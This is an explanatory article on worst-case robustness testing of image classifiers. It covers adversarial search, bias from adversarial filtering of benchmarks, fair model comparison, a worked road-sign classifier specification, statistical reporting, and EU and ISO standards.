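In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a road sign 0.6 metres wide is 24 pixels wide at 50 metres but only 2 pixels wide at 600 metres. Every model and every person will fail at 600 metres, so we can't learn anything useful about a model from its failure there.

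The model's intended use has to determine the range of each alteration. A classifier for a slow delivery van and one for a motorway coach need to be tested at different distances, even if they classify the same signs. The tester should also write the ranges down before testing any model, because someone who sees the results first can get almost any score by widening or narrowing the ranges. Scores aren't comparable between tests that use different alterations or ranges.

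### Can models that received different images be ranked?

An examiner's scores can in principle be compared across models even if the worst image differs for each, because the worst-case score is defined the same way for every model. But a search may get closer to the true worst case for one model than for another. Suppose it finds failures on 20% of the seeds for model A and on 30% for model B, while the true figures are 45% and 32%. Model A then wrongly ranks as more robust.

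A tester might try to avoid this by giving every model the same images, chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue against such tests for language models in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, and their argument applies equally to images. A new model can do well on such a test by making fewer errors than the earlier model or just by making different ones.

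Suppose two models, A and B, classify 1,000 images. Both are right on 800, only A is right on 100, only B is right on 50, and both are wrong on 50.

| Images in the test | Number | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Those that A gets wrong | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Those that B gets wrong | 150 | 67% | 0% |
| Those that A or B gets wrong | 200 | 50% | 25% |

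Filtering against A alone puts the weaker model first. Filtering against both models keeps A ahead, because it removes 800 right answers from each. But this second filter would put a third model, C, in first place, although C is the worst of the three. C is right on only 800 of the 1,000 images, but 120 of its 200 errors are on images that the filter removed. It gets 120 of the remaining 200 images right, so it scores 60%.

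In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how adversarial filtering changes the scores of 18 language models on four tests. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the texts, then removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right. In one of the tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, choosing from three possible answers. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version, but none exceeded 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model.

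The models' ranking depended on which model was used to filter the test. Except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, models dropped several places on tests they had helped to filter. Some of this change was probably noise, since the scores on the hardest versions were all close together. The filter also tended to select items on which human annotators had disagreed. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and plain accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases.

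Rankings aren't always so unstable. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how high a question had to score before it entered the test, and the order of the models hardly changed. But it varied only the threshold, whereas Phang and colleagues varied the filtering model. The bias can also affect models other than the one that does the filtering. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a DeepSeek model removed the easy programming problems, and this hurt a smaller Qwen model more than it hurt DeepSeek's own. Lan and colleagues, who filtered SABRE with a single model, warn that its average score isn't a general ranking.

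### Three ways to make the comparison fairer

An examiner can search against every model separately, with the same seeds, alteration space and query budget. This comes close to the periodic "adversarial competitions" that Bowman and Dahl suggest holding alongside ordinary tests, which compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each system. The budget should include the tester's effort, since a week spent adjusting the search to one model makes the comparison unfair even if every model gets the same number of queries. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equally good searches, as FAB's results in the table above show.

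The tester can also collect a large pool of images without using any of the models, then select the ones on which the models disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, gathered 168,000 photographs from Flickr and ran 11 classifiers on all of them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they chose 30 photographs on which the two confidently gave very different answers. Five people then checked which answers fitted the photographs. This required labels for only 1,650 photographs, and a larger pool wouldn't have needed more.

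In 53.5% of cases, exactly one classifier was right. The resulting ranking mostly agreed with the ImageNet ranking (rank correlation 0.89), but PNASNet-5-Large fell from third place to seventh. VGG16BN and ResNet34 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 73.36% and 73.31%, yet VGG16BN finished two places higher and also overtook ResNet101.

Wang and colleagues point out that their method only ranks classifiers relative to one another. If two classifiers make the same mistake on a photograph, they agree, so the method never selects that photograph to compare them. The method can't show that the top-ranked classifier is good enough to use.

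Cross-testing makes a comparison based on separate searches fairer by also giving each model the images that made the others fail. In another invented case, separate searches find failures on 80 of 400 seeds for A and 110 for B. When A receives the 110 images that made B fail, it fails on 50 seeds that its own search had missed. B fails on only 5 more seeds when it receives A's images. The totals become 130 for A and 115 for B, which reverses the order. A had appeared more robust because its failures were harder for the search to find.

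Cross-testing has a bias too, because failures usually carry over more readily between similar models. It therefore tests an unusual model less severely, so testers should report scores from both before and after cross-testing.

### A specification for a road-sign classifier

The examiner below is for an imaginary classifier that recognizes 40 types of sign for a delivery van in towns. Its ranges and budgets are illustrative and don't come from a standard.

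The tester starts with how the classifier will be used. The van travels at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If it reacts within a second and brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs 13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 3), or about 46 metres, to stop. The classifier must therefore recognise a stop sign from that distance. The tester sets the other ranges by similar reasoning.

| Factor | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
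| Distance | 10 to 50 m | Stopping distance of 46 m |
| Horizontal angle of the sign | −40° to 40° | Turned posts and bends in the road |
| Tilt of the sign | −10° to 10° | Bent posts |
| Height of the sun | 5° to 60° | Delivery hours |
| Light on the sign | 100 to 100,000 lux | From a very dark day to direct sun |
| Visibility | 100 m to 10 km | The company stops deliveries in thicker fog |
| Area covered by leaves or dirt | 0% to 15%, never the symbol | Common in streets, and the sign stays readable |

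The renderer rejects impossible combinations, such as thick fog with direct sun. Before testing a model, the tester shows people signs under the most extreme combinations, because people who can read a clean sign in fog and a dirty sign in clear air may not be able to read a dirty sign in fog. Seven factors give at most 2⁷ = 128 combinations of lowest and highest values, few enough to check by hand for several types of sign. If people misread signs in some of these combinations, the tester narrows the ranges.

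The seeds are 800 different signs in different streets, 20 of each type. The tester uses half of them to set up the examiner and keeps the other half for the final test. If the model misreads a sign even in an easy view, that seed stays in the test and counts as a failure. Removing such seeds would give each model a different set and favour models with many ordinary errors.

For each seed, the examiner runs three searches of 500 queries each: random choice, Bayesian optimisation and the evolution strategy from Madan and colleagues' camera tests. It keeps the single worst image found across all three. 400 seeds therefore require 600,000 images, which takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes at 50 images per second. The random search also provides the average-case score without extra queries, because its choices don't depend on the model's outputs.

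A small program between the examiner and the classifier can plant a weakness for the examiner to find, without access to the network. The program returns a wrong answer when the horizontal angle is between 20° and 24°, the distance is between 30 and 32 metres and the tilt is between 4° and 6°. Otherwise, it passes on the classifier's answer unchanged. This region takes up 5% × 5% × 10% = 0.025% of the space, so 500 random queries have only a 12% chance of reaching it. A search that finds it on 95% of the seeds is clearly better than chance.

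The program should also lower the probability of the right answer gradually as the settings approach the region. If the probability dropped abruptly at the edge, no search could do better than random guessing. Real failures may have sharper or gentler edges than the planted failure, so several degrees of sharpness are worth trying.

The renderer supplies the correct label for each picture, but people still need to check whether the signs are readable in the worst image for each seed. They should see these images mixed with an equal number that the classifier got right, without knowing which is which and with no time limit. The results don't fairly compare people with the classifier, because the search selected the worst images to fool the classifier, not people.

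Repeated queries matter most for vision-language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. If a model makes a random mistake on 2% of queries whatever the picture, the chance of at least one mistake in 500 queries is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.99%, so almost every seed would seem to have a failure. Showing each worst image ten more times, and counting it only if the model fails on most of them, removes nearly all of these false failures. Croce and Hein likewise averaged their results over five runs for defences that contain a random element. The tester should also repeat the whole search from other starting points to find out how much the score depends on luck.

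Finally, the tester fixes every setting and runs the examiner on the 400 reserved seeds. The reserved seeds are especially important if the developers have used the earlier failures to repair the model, since it may now handle only those signs.

### What to report

A single number doesn't show how hard the examiner had to search for failures. The table shows the share of seeds with at least one failure for the road-sign classifier, using invented results.

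| Queries per seed | Random search | Best adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 6% | 7% |
| 100 | 9% | 17% |
| 500 | 11% | 23% |

The first row is the ordinary failure rate under random conditions, so the average accuracy is about 97%. The adaptive search is still finding new failures between 100 and 500 queries, which suggests that 500 aren't enough. A curve that had leveled off would be more reassuring but not conclusive, since PGD also levels off when it gets stuck.

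Suppose all the searches together find failures on 104 of the 400 seeds, and people reject 8 of these because the sign is unreadable. That leaves 96 seeds, a failure rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 28%. This interval accounts only for chance in which signs were sampled. The true worst-case rate may be above 28% if the searches missed many failures.

The tester should calculate the uncertainty from the number of seeds, not the number of images, because 1,500 pictures of one sign don't show how the model handles other signs. Similarly, for SABRE, Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores on 20,000 random resamples of the test cases, keeping each case's questions together.

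Using the same seeds for every model makes comparisons more precise. Suppose model A fails on 96 of 400 seeds and model B fails on 120, a difference of 6 percentage points. If each model had received a separate set of seeds, the margin of error would be about 6.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance. If they received the same seeds and both failed on 80 of them, 16 failures are specific to A and 40 to B. The margin of error is then about 3.6 points, and B is probably worse under this search.

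Random tests must be much larger to distinguish between very good models. Bowman and Dahl note that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much test data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Searching for failures eases this problem by making them more common. But if the search defeats every model on nearly every seed, all the scores are close to total failure, and the number of queries before the first failure becomes the more useful comparison.

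If random tests find no failure at all, the tester can still give an upper limit. A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so after 3,000 passes in a row, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This holds only if the tester draws the images independently and in the proportions that matter in use. It limits the average failure rate, not the worst case, and the queries of an adaptive search don't qualify because each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

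If the seed images are a random sample, the results on them can be used to estimate how often the search would find a failure on other images of the same kind. For example, if the full search found no failure on any of 400 randomly sampled signs, it would probably find one on fewer than 3/400, or 0.75%, of all such signs. A stronger search might still find failures more often.

### Legal and technical standards

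No law or standard in the European Union yet prescribes a test like this. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, but it sets no minimum score. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and that security measures should cover adversarial examples.

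These duties don't apply yet. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The legal basis for the delay is the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026).

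*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, calls for recorded test reports on how a system performs under difficult or imperfect conditions. The examiner's results could form part of such a report.

A road-sign classifier in a van would mostly fall outside Article 15. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. The Commission must instead take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

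The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither sets a minimum score.

A formal proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which a search can't. Croce and Hein cite a proof that one classifier of handwritten digits has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its robust accuracy lies between the two figures. Proofs this tight are rare, and in 2020 the networks that allowed such proofs were less robust to larger changes to colour photographs than the best networks without them. For the road-sign classifier, the tester would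 probably have to rely on searches and justify the ranges and budgets case by case.
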